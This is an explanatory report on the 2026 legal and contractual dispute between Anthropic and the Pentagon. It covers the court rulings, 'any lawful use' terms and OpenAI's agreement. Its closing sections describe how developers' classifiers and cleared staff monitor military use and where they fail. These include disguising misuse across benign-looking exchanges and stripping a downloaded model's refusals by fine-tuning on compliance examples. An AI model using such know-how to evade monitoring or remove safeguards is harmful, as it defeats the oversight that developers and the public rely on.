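Lin held that the definition in Section 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, but Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. She reasoned that the limits Congress wrote into the statute would be meaningless if the Pentagon could label any supplier an adversary because it found the company hard to trust.

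The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth said that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither the file nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided the risk assessment, although the regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had moved this work to his office, but he did not claim that anyone had amended the regulation. His memorandum was dated 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth publicly announced its conclusion.

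#### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic also argued that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using Claude. Lin rejected this claim because Anthropic had mentioned procurement statutes only in passing, and a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. The rejection had limited practical effect, because she had already found that the order was unlawful retaliation and could forbid agencies to carry it out on that ground.

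The five agencies that had taken only provisional steps defeated a separate claim that they had issued unauthorised orders against Anthropic, and four bodies that had apparently done nothing won on every claim.

Lin set aside the designation, decided to grant a permanent injunction, and refused the government's request for a seven-day pause. Agencies remained free to end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

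Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The uncertainty is a real problem, but it is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows.

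### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The Washington court had leaned toward the government in April, when it refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. In its order, reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the court called the questions in the case "novel and difficult". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

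On 25 September the same three judges upheld the designation two to one in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

#### Why motive did not matter

Anthropic argued that Section 4713 is aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, but the majority gave its words a neutral meaning. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

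On that reading, a company can be a supply chain risk even if its intentions are good. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions were "noble", in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The D.C. Circuit's opinion cites three facts in support of the Pentagon's decision: Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over an operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin had inferred much less from similar evidence, which included the refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the executive's comment about an operation.

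The majority's argument is strongest for restrictions built into the model, because a refusal during an operation denies the user a function. It is less convincing for the two restrictions that caused the dispute, which existed only in the contract.

The neutral reading is also very broad. Every software company controls how its product works, and every licence rules out some uses. For example, a mapping company that limits an agency to 500 users would arguably fit the wording. The main remaining restraint is that exclusion must be necessary, with no less intrusive measure reasonably available. The majority applied this requirement leniently, letting Hegseth choose "a clean break" over a detailed study of how each prime contractor used Claude.

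#### Why the lack of remote access did not help

Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" in models running on Pentagon systems. This point had badly damaged the government's case in California. Katsas replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It will need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic decides how to train each of them.

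Lin had also considered future versions, but she gave weight to the Pentagon's power to test a new model and decide whether to install it. The majority found it enough that the Pentagon continued to depend on Anthropic's training choices. That reasoning applies to any developer of a closed model that the customer has to replace every few months.

#### Notice and retaliation

The Pentagon had claimed urgency to skip advance notice. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March and replied to them, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. It also held that a later hearing satisfied the Constitution because of the need to act quickly. But a later hearing seems a poor substitute for an earlier one when it is before the same official who has publicly called his decision "final". Lin had declined to assume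 that an earlier warning would have made no difference.

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But it found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for that advocacy.

#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson concluded that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse incorrectly states in its summary of the case that she argued Anthropic did.

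She thought "manipulate", read alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", as CCIA quotes her. A company that states its restrictions openly and enforces them honestly is not acting subversively or deceptively. She objected that the majority's reading makes a supplier a certain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

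She also considered what would happen to Anthropic's replacement. The next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to narrower threats. The majority can fairly point to the change from "adversary" to "any person", which shows that the threat can come from anyone, including a disloyal employee or an American firm. But the change does not show that openly refusing a term is a threat, so Henderson has the better reading of the verbs.

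### How both rulings can stand

The courts ruled on different government actions under different statutes. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252, but that her decision did not control its own review under Section 4713. Lin could not review the Section 4713 designation because Congress gave that task to the D.C. Circuit alone.

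The combined result is that the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling bars the government-wide ban and the boycott. A company that writes logistics software for the army can't use Claude for that job but can use it on a version for supermarkets. After Lin's preliminary injunction in March, the law firm A&O Shearman had already warned contractors that they still had duties under Section 4713.

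The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin read Michael's memorandum as evidence of retaliation for speech, while the majority in Washington saw a dispute over a contract term. Anthropic's refusal of the clause may have caused the Section 4713 exclusion, and anger at its public statements may have caused the wider measures, but Hegseth signed both designations on the same day and the memorandum was the main support for each. Neither court binds the other, so the difference will remain unless a higher court resolves it.

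That could happen in more than one way. Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. In California, the government appealed against the March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

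### What a supplier can still refuse

Neither court ordered Anthropic to sign the clause or to supply Claude without its restrictions. A supplier may still refuse any use if it is willing to risk losing the customer. If that customer is the Pentagon, it may also officially label the supplier a security risk and bar other companies from using the supplier in their Pentagon work. Other agency heads could try to use Section 4713 in the same way, though each would have to make the required findings for their own agency.

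A developer with mostly commercial customers could survive that loss, but one that sells mainly to defence contractors might not. Lin's ruling matters most to the first kind of developer, because it stops the Pentagon from extending the exclusion to the company's private business.

Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Keeping quiet might avoid provoking an official, but it would not necessarily protect a contractor. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion because Anthropic refused a term, so a company that refuses the same term in private is just as exposed. A company that stays quiet would also give up its best argument under the California ruling, that the government punished it for what it said in public.

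## What does a contract for "any lawful use" allow?

OpenAI accepted a version of the "any lawful use" term that Anthropic refused. Under such a term, what the customer may do with a model depends on what the law permits, who interprets it and who can change it.

### The Pentagon's standard term

Hegseth set out the demand in a memorandum on AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

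Two other orders in the memorandum affect what "lawful" means in practice. Hegseth told Emil Michael to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. He also told the Pentagon's AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with the memorandum. Some of the main limits on military AI are departmental policies. If a contract permits any lawful use and only a policy prevents a particular use, the Pentagon can remove the policy without asking the supplier. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

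President Trump took the approach further on 5 June in a memorandum known as NSPM-11, which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the military. According to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company can block, disable or materially modify an AI system they rely on. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The January memorandum was about usage policies, but the June one could also reach restrictions built into the product, because a filter that refuses requests is another way for the supplier to block a use.

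The January memorandum also objected to "ideological" tuning of models, and that objection has already led to contract language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers templates requiring suppliers to document that their language models are truthful and politically neutral. Buyers may adapt the wording but must comply with the White House directives behind it.

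### The draft clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a similar clause for civilian agencies on 6 March 2026, three days after Hegseth signed the designations against Anthropic. It wanted to add the clause to its Schedule contracts, the standing agreements through which agencies buy commercial products. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the draft clause would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose while the contract lasted. It would also have taken precedence over the seller's terms, including those the government had already accepted.

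Besides permitting any lawful use, the draft limited when an AI system could refuse a request. The law firm Baker Botts quotes a provision that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a company's discretionary policies. In the firm's view, the provision was aimed at the instructions, filters and use restrictions that a company adds around the model, and did not require anyone to retrain the model itself.

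Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on a larger developer's model, and the company accepted that developer's terms by clicking a box. The March draft would have made the company responsible for the developer's compliance with the clause. If the department then asked for an analysis that the developer's usage policy prohibits, the company would have to either refuse and breach its government contract or agree and breach its contract with the developer. Companies holding Schedule contracts would have had 60 days to accept the clause or lose access to that market.

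The draft was also inconsistent. It required truthful answers, but developers train models to refuse some questions because the models cannot answer them reliably. Removing those refusals would make false answers more likely.

Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a much narrower version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new clause applies only when a large language model processes government data. The clause exempts models inside common commercial products such as word processors. It divides the obligations among four kinds of company, from the model's developer to the firm that delivers the finished service.

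The most important change narrowed the licence. The government could now use the model only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract, and would get only the features that the supplier sells commercially. An agency that bought a model to summarise benefit claims could no longer rely on that licence to screen visa applicants. It could still write a broader purpose into the contract at the start, but the supplier would see that purpose before signing. The law firm's summary of the redraft does not mention the March ban on refusals. A licence for the commercial product would seem to include the product's ordinary refusals, though that would depend on the exact wording.

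The June version was also a proposal, with comments due by 3 August. Neither draft binds a supplier unless GSA adopts a final clause and puts it into contracts.

### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. It published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added more on 2 March, but has not published the whole contract. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific wording in March, a spokesperson sent links to earlier statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

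The agreement begins by permitting the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The last two conditions are weaker limits than they look, because the Pentagon decides what its operations require and the published text does not identify the protocols.

#### Weapons and high-stakes decisions

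The next clause prohibits using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control, the clause prohibits nothing, and the Pentagon writes Department policy itself. The word "independently" may narrow the ban further, since the Pentagon could argue that a model does not direct a weapon independently if it shares the task with an operator or another program.

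The clause likewise bars the system from making other high-stakes decisions only where the same laws and policies already reserve them for a human. It therefore gave OpenAI a contractual remedy for conduct that was already against the rules, but did not prohibit any additional uses.

The contract also cites the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to pass rigorous testing under realistic conditions before deployment. This requirement governs how well the weapon must work, and a weapon that passes may still select its own targets.

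#### Surveillance in the original text

For intelligence work, the Pentagon promised to handle private information in compliance with rules that already applied to it before it signed. These include the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches; the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA); Executive Order 12333, which contains the president's basic rules for intelligence agencies; and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose.

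The agreement then prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities". Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, an article published just after the deal, finds a gap in almost every part of that phrase. Monitoring under any constraint, such as a supervisor's approval, is arguably not "unconstrained". An agency that thinks it can legally buy location data without a warrant may not regard the data as "private". The words "as consistent with these authorities" tie the ban to the same authorities the government cites to defend buying the data.

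A final sentence bars use for domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit it, so here too the contract adds no restriction beyond those in the law. The Act, passed in 1878, restricts the use of the military to enforce civilian law.

#### The additions of March 2026

After widespread criticism, Altman went back to the Pentagon, and the two sides agreed to add two sentences to the contract. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that they had not yet formally signed the new language. In a September statement, OpenAI said its signed agreement reflected its restrictions, including the one on mass domestic surveillance.

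The first new sentence bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

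This text goes further than the original because it names a practice that the government considers legal. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, made that point in comments that the blogger thezvi quoted in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. Carson thought the language was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith, but he also described how a Pentagon lawyer acting in bad faith might get around it.

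That lawyer would start with "surveillance", which FISA defines in terms of intercepting communications. Since the contract cites FISA, the lawyer could argue that analysing purchased records is not surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following a person over time, so a single query, such as which phones were near a certain street on a certain day, might be neither.

The argument about "surveillance" is weak, because the second sentence expressly includes commercially acquired data. If analysing purchased data could never count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring, those words would have no effect, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless. The argument about single queries is stronger. A list of everyone who visited a mosque last Friday can do great harm even if nobody follows those people afterwards.

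The word "intentionally" leaves a different gap, because American surveillance law distinguishes between seeking Americans' data and acquiring it by accident while looking for something else. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, gives the example of an agency that taps an undersea cable to find terrorists' messages. The agency may also pick up data on millions of Americans, keep it, and later search it for a particular person. The Pentagon could say that it never intended to surveil those Americans in collecting the data. It would be harder to call the later search for a named American unintentional, so the new language constrains such searches more than it constrains collection.

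#### Which version of the law?

OpenAI told the public that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing a policy. The published text only partly supports this. The reference to Directive 3000.09 is dated, but it appears in the sentence about testing. The ban on directing autonomous weapons depends on what "Department policy requires", and the general permission refers to "applicable law", with no date for either.

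Astral Codex Ten's expert doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. Most of the legal opinions thezvi collected agreed, although thezvi saw a case for treating the dated directive as fixed. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the company had meant the law at the time of signing, which it could easily have written into the contract.

### Why OpenAI thinks its terms protect more

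OpenAI argued that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. It announced three "red lines", which covered Anthropic's two subjects and also banned high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. It said other developers had weakened their models' safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI would instead run the model in the cloud, keep control of its own technical safeguards, and involve security-cleared staff. The company could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

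This comparison has some merit. A usage policy protects nobody if the supplier cannot detect a breach, and Judge Lin later found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual. OpenAI also tried to calm the dispute by asking the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and telling the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

But this argument is mainly about technology, and the contract may weaken it. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law quoted by Transformer, asked which provision prevails if OpenAI's safeguards block a lawful use. The company claims "full discretion" over the safeguards, while the Pentagon is permitted to use the technology for all lawful purposes. The published extracts do not resolve the conflict. NSPM-11 has since directed agencies to seek clauses that favour the government.

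### The critics' case

Critics objected most to the difference between OpenAI's public red lines and the contract. The company announced "no use" of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, without exceptions, but the contract bans this only where another rule requires human control. According to Transformer, a source told The Verge that every term depended on whether a use was technically legal.

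OpenAI's staff also struggled to explain how the original agreement covered purchased data. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, at first claimed that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse such data in bulk, though defence agencies had told Congress that they bought it. She later conceded that the company could not prevent an agency from buying data, but maintained that the contract banned mass domestic surveillance. Neither she nor Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, could point to the clause that did so. The additions of 2 March included such a clause, so this criticism was right about the original agreement but only partly right about the amended one.

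Those additions are surprising given why the talks with Anthropic had failed days earlier. According to a New York Times account that Transformer quotes, Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, but wanted a binding promise that nobody would use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans, such as location and browsing records. Michael refused, and afterwards complained publicly that Anthropic had wanted to stop the Pentagon from using "any PUBLIC database".

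The Pentagon may have responded to public pressure by giving a friendlier supplier what it had denied Anthropic. It may also have thought that the OpenAI wording would barely restrict it, since the agreement left out its intelligence agencies and banned only "deliberate" tracking. Or it may read the clause more narrowly than OpenAI does. The two companies could not discuss their negotiations with each other during the talks, because OpenAI believed antitrust law forbade it.

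#### What the contract papers add

In September, two articles based on documents released under the Freedom of Information Act revealed parts of the contract. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the version dated 27 February, which provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military commands. The government blacked out that version's entire "System Oversight" section, which could contain the answer to Tillipman's question.

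The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an earlier version of the contract, in which OpenAI was to supply national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the language. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appeared in no active contract with the company. A government lawyer had confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The 27 February version has the same heading for this work, but the government blacked out the text below it.

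Both parties have specifically denied the phrase, so it was probably a draft. The request is still informative because a contract that permits every lawful use leaves the model's refusals as one of the few limits, and the Pentagon asked for as few refusals as possible.

### Agreements with other laboratories

Much less is public about the other companies' terms. In July 2025, Google and xAI signed prototype contracts like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, each worth up to $200 million. Under all four contracts, the companies advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, forecast risks from upcoming models, and join its staff in simulations of real situations. In return, the Pentagon may brief them on its missions and plans.

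The contracts for classified networks came later. By the time OpenAI signed, the Pentagon had agreed with xAI to run its Grok model on the classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. On 1 May, Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, listed contracts with OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI.

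It is hard to tell whether these companies negotiated any limits. The Intercept found no oversight section like OpenAI's in the papers it had received from Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks, which may contain one. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) says only that the new deals "appear to" give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models. Since Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" term for all AI contracts, the companies probably accepted some form of it, but any exceptions they obtained are not public.

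### Example: location data on a whole city

Suppose a military intelligence unit suspects that foreign agents are watching a naval base in Virginia. It buys a year of location records from a data broker, covering several hundred thousand phones in the surrounding city. Each record contains a device number, a time and a position, but no name. A model works out where each phone is at night and during working hours, matches those places to home addresses and employers, then flags the people who pass the base unusually often. The unit now has a year of movements for most of the city, although it was looking for only a few foreigners.

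#### What the law permits

The government's position is that buying this data needs no warrant. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company, but defence agencies do not think the ruling covers data on open sale. According to Transformer, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it buys bulk smartphone location data without a warrant. The NSA confirmed in 2024 that it buys browsing data.

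Astral Codex Ten overstates the government's freedom when it says the government can do whatever it wants with purchased data, apart from some phone location data covered by the 2018 case. Pentagon directives require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The unit in the example has one, so the requirement would not stop it.

The main practical limit used to be the cost of studying so many records, but a model largely removes that cost. It can also combine the location data with messages or browsing records. The contributors' most alarming example is a "presumed loyalty" score for every citizen.

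#### Who could change the rule

Congress could require a warrant for purchased data, and the Supreme Court could extend its 2018 ruling. A court challenge would be hard to start because people rarely learn that an agency has bought their records. The president can amend Executive Order 12333, and the Pentagon can amend its directives. Either could loosen or tighten the rules without a supplier's agreement.

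The executive can also change what it considers lawful without changing any text. After the September 2001 attacks, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that President George W. Bush could authorise the warrantless mass collection of phone and internet records. The administration later placed the programme under statute and court supervision, and Congress eventually ended it. For part of that time, a contract for "all lawful purposes" would arguably have covered the programme, at least as the government's lawyers understood the law.

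#### What a contractual ban would have added

Under the promise Anthropic wanted, the unit would have broken the contract as soon as it ran Claude on the broker's records, and nobody would have had to decide whether the project counted as surveillance. This promise was clearer than Anthropic's existing restriction on "mass domestic surveillance", a term that has no standard definition in American law.

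OpenAI's amended terms instead leave the case open to dispute. The unit would say that it was looking for foreigners, so it did not intentionally surveil Americans. OpenAI could answer that the unit deliberately tracked every phone in the city, knowing that Americans owned nearly all of them. OpenAI's argument is stronger, but the Pentagon would decide first. The outcome would also depend on who employs the unit. The Defense Intelligence Agency would need a new agreement before using the model at all, but a fleet's own intelligence staff might not count as an intelligence agency.

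Either ban would give the supplier grounds to object and end the contract if it found out about a violation, but neither would stop the purchase or prevent the unit from using another company's model.

### Example: a weapon that selects its own targets

OpenAI's contract cites the main American policy on autonomous weapons, a directive that the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and replaced with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon attacks targets that the operator selects. The 2023 version created a working group to support reviews by senior officials, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

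Suppose an air force unit sends armed drones to find mobile missile launchers. An officer chooses the area, the type of target and a two-hour period. A model in a data centre analyses the video, classifies vehicles as launchers and directs the drones to attack them. Nobody approves the individual strikes, so the weapon is autonomous under the directive.

#### What the law permits

The general law on armed force still applies, including the ban on attacking civilians. Astral Codex Ten's contributors knew of no statute that specifically regulates autonomous weapons. The directive does not ban them, but it requires testing, senior review, and a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

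The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version, since it leaves open what counts as appropriate and who decides. The US government has called the word "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons and situations. In the example, the Pentagon could conclude that the officer exercised enough judgment by choosing the area, the target type and the time.

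This flexibility makes some sense, because a ship's missile defences may have only seconds to respond and would be useless if a person had to approve each shot. But the same standard can also allow the drones, and the organisation that wants to use a weapon decides whether it meets the standard.

It is also uncertain which systems the directive covers. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should include both the drone or missile that strikes and the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. Under a narrower definition, the Pentagon might treat a model that produces target lists at headquarters as office software.

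#### Who could change the rule

The Pentagon can rewrite the directive by itself, and the deputy secretary of defence approved the 2023 version. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year after that. On 24 July, Just Security, a legal publication, described the update as still pending. The Barrier Removal Board might also be able to waive parts of the directive, because no statute imposes them.

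Congress has so far intervened mainly by asking for information. A provision reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defence secretary to give notice of waivers, which makes them more visible but does not prevent them. Congress could enact a firmer rule. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a first step in July, a Senate committee's approval of a bill, but the bill needed further approval to become law.

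#### What a contractual ban would have added

OpenAI's clause may not cover the drones. Its ban applies where law or policy requires "human control", while the directive requires that people be able to exercise "human judgment". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that no policy requires human control over each strike, so the ban never applies. The ban would probably also weaken if the Pentagon weakened the directive.

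OpenAI answers that autonomous weapons need a model on the device, and that its agreement covers only the cloud. Astral Codex Ten replies that a model in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. The drones in the example work this way.

Anthropic's restriction would have prohibited the operation whatever the directive said. The Pentagon can change a directive on its own, but to go ahead with Claude it would have needed Anthropic's agreement to change the contract. If an operator had approved each strike after a two-second look at the screen, the weapon would have been semi-autonomous, and a ban on autonomous warfare would have covered it only if the contract specified how much attention the operator had to give.

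During the talks, the Pentagon offered Anthropic a clause promising human oversight and the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". According to thezvi, Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words would let the Pentagon avoid keeping the promise. The Pentagon would have decided what was appropriate, just as it does under the directive.

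## Can a developer see or stop a forbidden use?

A contractual ban on autonomous drone strikes helps a developer only if the developer finds out that the customer has broken it. Whether the developer can detect a forbidden strike and prevent the next one depends mainly on who runs the model and the software around it. Anthropic supplied Claude Gov for systems that Anthropic cannot access. OpenAI says it runs its own checks on the Pentagon's use of its models, and some other developers publish models for anyone to download.

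### A model on the customer's classified network

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and sets a usage policy. Claude Gov has a much weaker version of this software. It records a risk score for prompts but cannot block a request or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

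Neither side disputed Lin's account of what happens after Anthropic hands over a model. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

Once the model is in use, it does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model, shut it down or send a software update, so any change requires a new model.

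If a military unit used Claude Gov to analyse the movements of everyone in an American city, its staff would know immediately, and a prime contractor running the platform might notice. Anthropic would learn of it only from a report by one of them, a leak or a news story, which might take years or never come. Asking about an operation is also risky, since the Pentagon cited one executive's reported question as a reason to distrust the company.

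If Anthropic learned of the breach, it could complain, sue over the contract or withhold the next model, but the installed copy would keep working. Withholding the next model is a serious threat when competitors release better ones every few months, and the appeals court in Washington gave this dependence on new models more weight than Lin did. But withholding a model is too slow to stop an operation already under way.

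### A model behind the developer's own classifiers

OpenAI runs safeguards in the cloud for the Pentagon, including classifiers, programs that score text for signs of a forbidden use and can block a request or flag it for review. The company says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

Within seconds, a classifier could catch an obvious breach, such as a request to list everyone who attended a protest in Chicago. It has more trouble when the breach depends on facts outside the request. In the earlier drone example, a model receives video and classifies vehicles as missile launchers. The request may look the same whether an officer approves each strike or the drones attack automatically. In the naval base example, the coordinates would show that the phones were in Virginia, but a classifier could not tell what the unit did with the results. OpenAI's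 claim of verification therefore seems too strong, especially for weapons.

Users can also disguise what they are doing. Common Dreams describes a report in which Anthropic found that governments such as those of China, Iran and Mali had used Claude to gather information about journalists and dissidents. In a passage on biology, the report warns that sophisticated users can make each exchange look beneficial, although analysing the exchanges together may reveal misuse. A developer with access to the records can therefore detect some breaches that it missed at first. On a classified system, only staff with security clearances could read those records.

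Another problem is that when requests are numerous and violations are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose the Pentagon sends a million requests a day, and ten of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags one legitimate request in a thousand would raise nine correct alarms and about a thousand false ones. Blocking every flagged request would interrupt about a thousand legitimate tasks a day. If the classifier only flagged requests, cleared staff would have to review every alarm, and the developer would discover a breach only when someone reached it in the queue. A less sensitive classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more violations.

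A developer that serves its own model can cut off access, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. This can happen quickly, as it did when Anthropic withdrew its commercial models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. The day after Amazon's chief executive told US officials that users might be able to bypass the models' safeguards, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that export controls would bar all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Lawfare reports that Anthropic complied by cutting off both models for every customer. Anthropic was obeying the government, but a developer could use the same control to enforce its own rules, as Microsoft did when it withdrew services from an Israeli military customer.

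OpenAI's right to terminate its agreement may not let it cut off the Pentagon immediately. The blacked-out section on system oversight might show whether it can. NSPM-11 directs agencies to seek clauses that would prevent such a cut-off.

### What cleared staff can observe

OpenAI also promised to send security-cleared engineers to help the government and to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". These people could notice things a classifier cannot. For example, an engineer who helps connect a model to a drone control system can see whether the design includes a step for human approval.

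But even staff with a clearance normally see only what their own work requires, so an engineer at one command may know nothing about a secret project at another. The engineer may never learn what happens to a list of names after an analyst copies it into another system. Secrecy rules also limit whom the engineer can tell. If the executive who decides whether to end the contract has no clearance for the programme, the engineer may be unable to explain what went wrong.

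OpenAI's published account describes its staff "in the loop" as helping the government and improving the systems over time. It does not give them the power to approve individual uses.

Anthropic's cleared engineers became an issue in the Washington case after Michael argued that the company could still affect its models once they were delivered. Anthropic responds in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that its engineers can reach a deployed model only if the Pentagon admits them, and that they then do the Pentagon's work under its oversight. If so, the engineers are poorly placed to sabotage a model, but they are also poorly placed to detect misuse, because a customer that wanted to break the rules could keep them away from the project.

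### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer then receives no prompts and has no account to suspend. The licence may prohibit certain uses, but the developer will probably hear about a violation only if the user describes it publicly or someone leaks it.

The developer could then sue for breach of the licence if it can identify the user and bring the case before a court with jurisdiction over them. This might work against a company in the same country but is nearly useless against a foreign army. The developer cannot recall the files. It could stop publishing new versions, but that would deny them to every other user too, and the violator would still have the old one.

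A classified network is almost as hard for a developer to monitor as a downloaded model, but Anthropic at least knew who its customer was and could withhold the next model from that customer alone. Someone who downloads a model can also remove the developer's safeguards by leaving out any separate filter and training the model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing.

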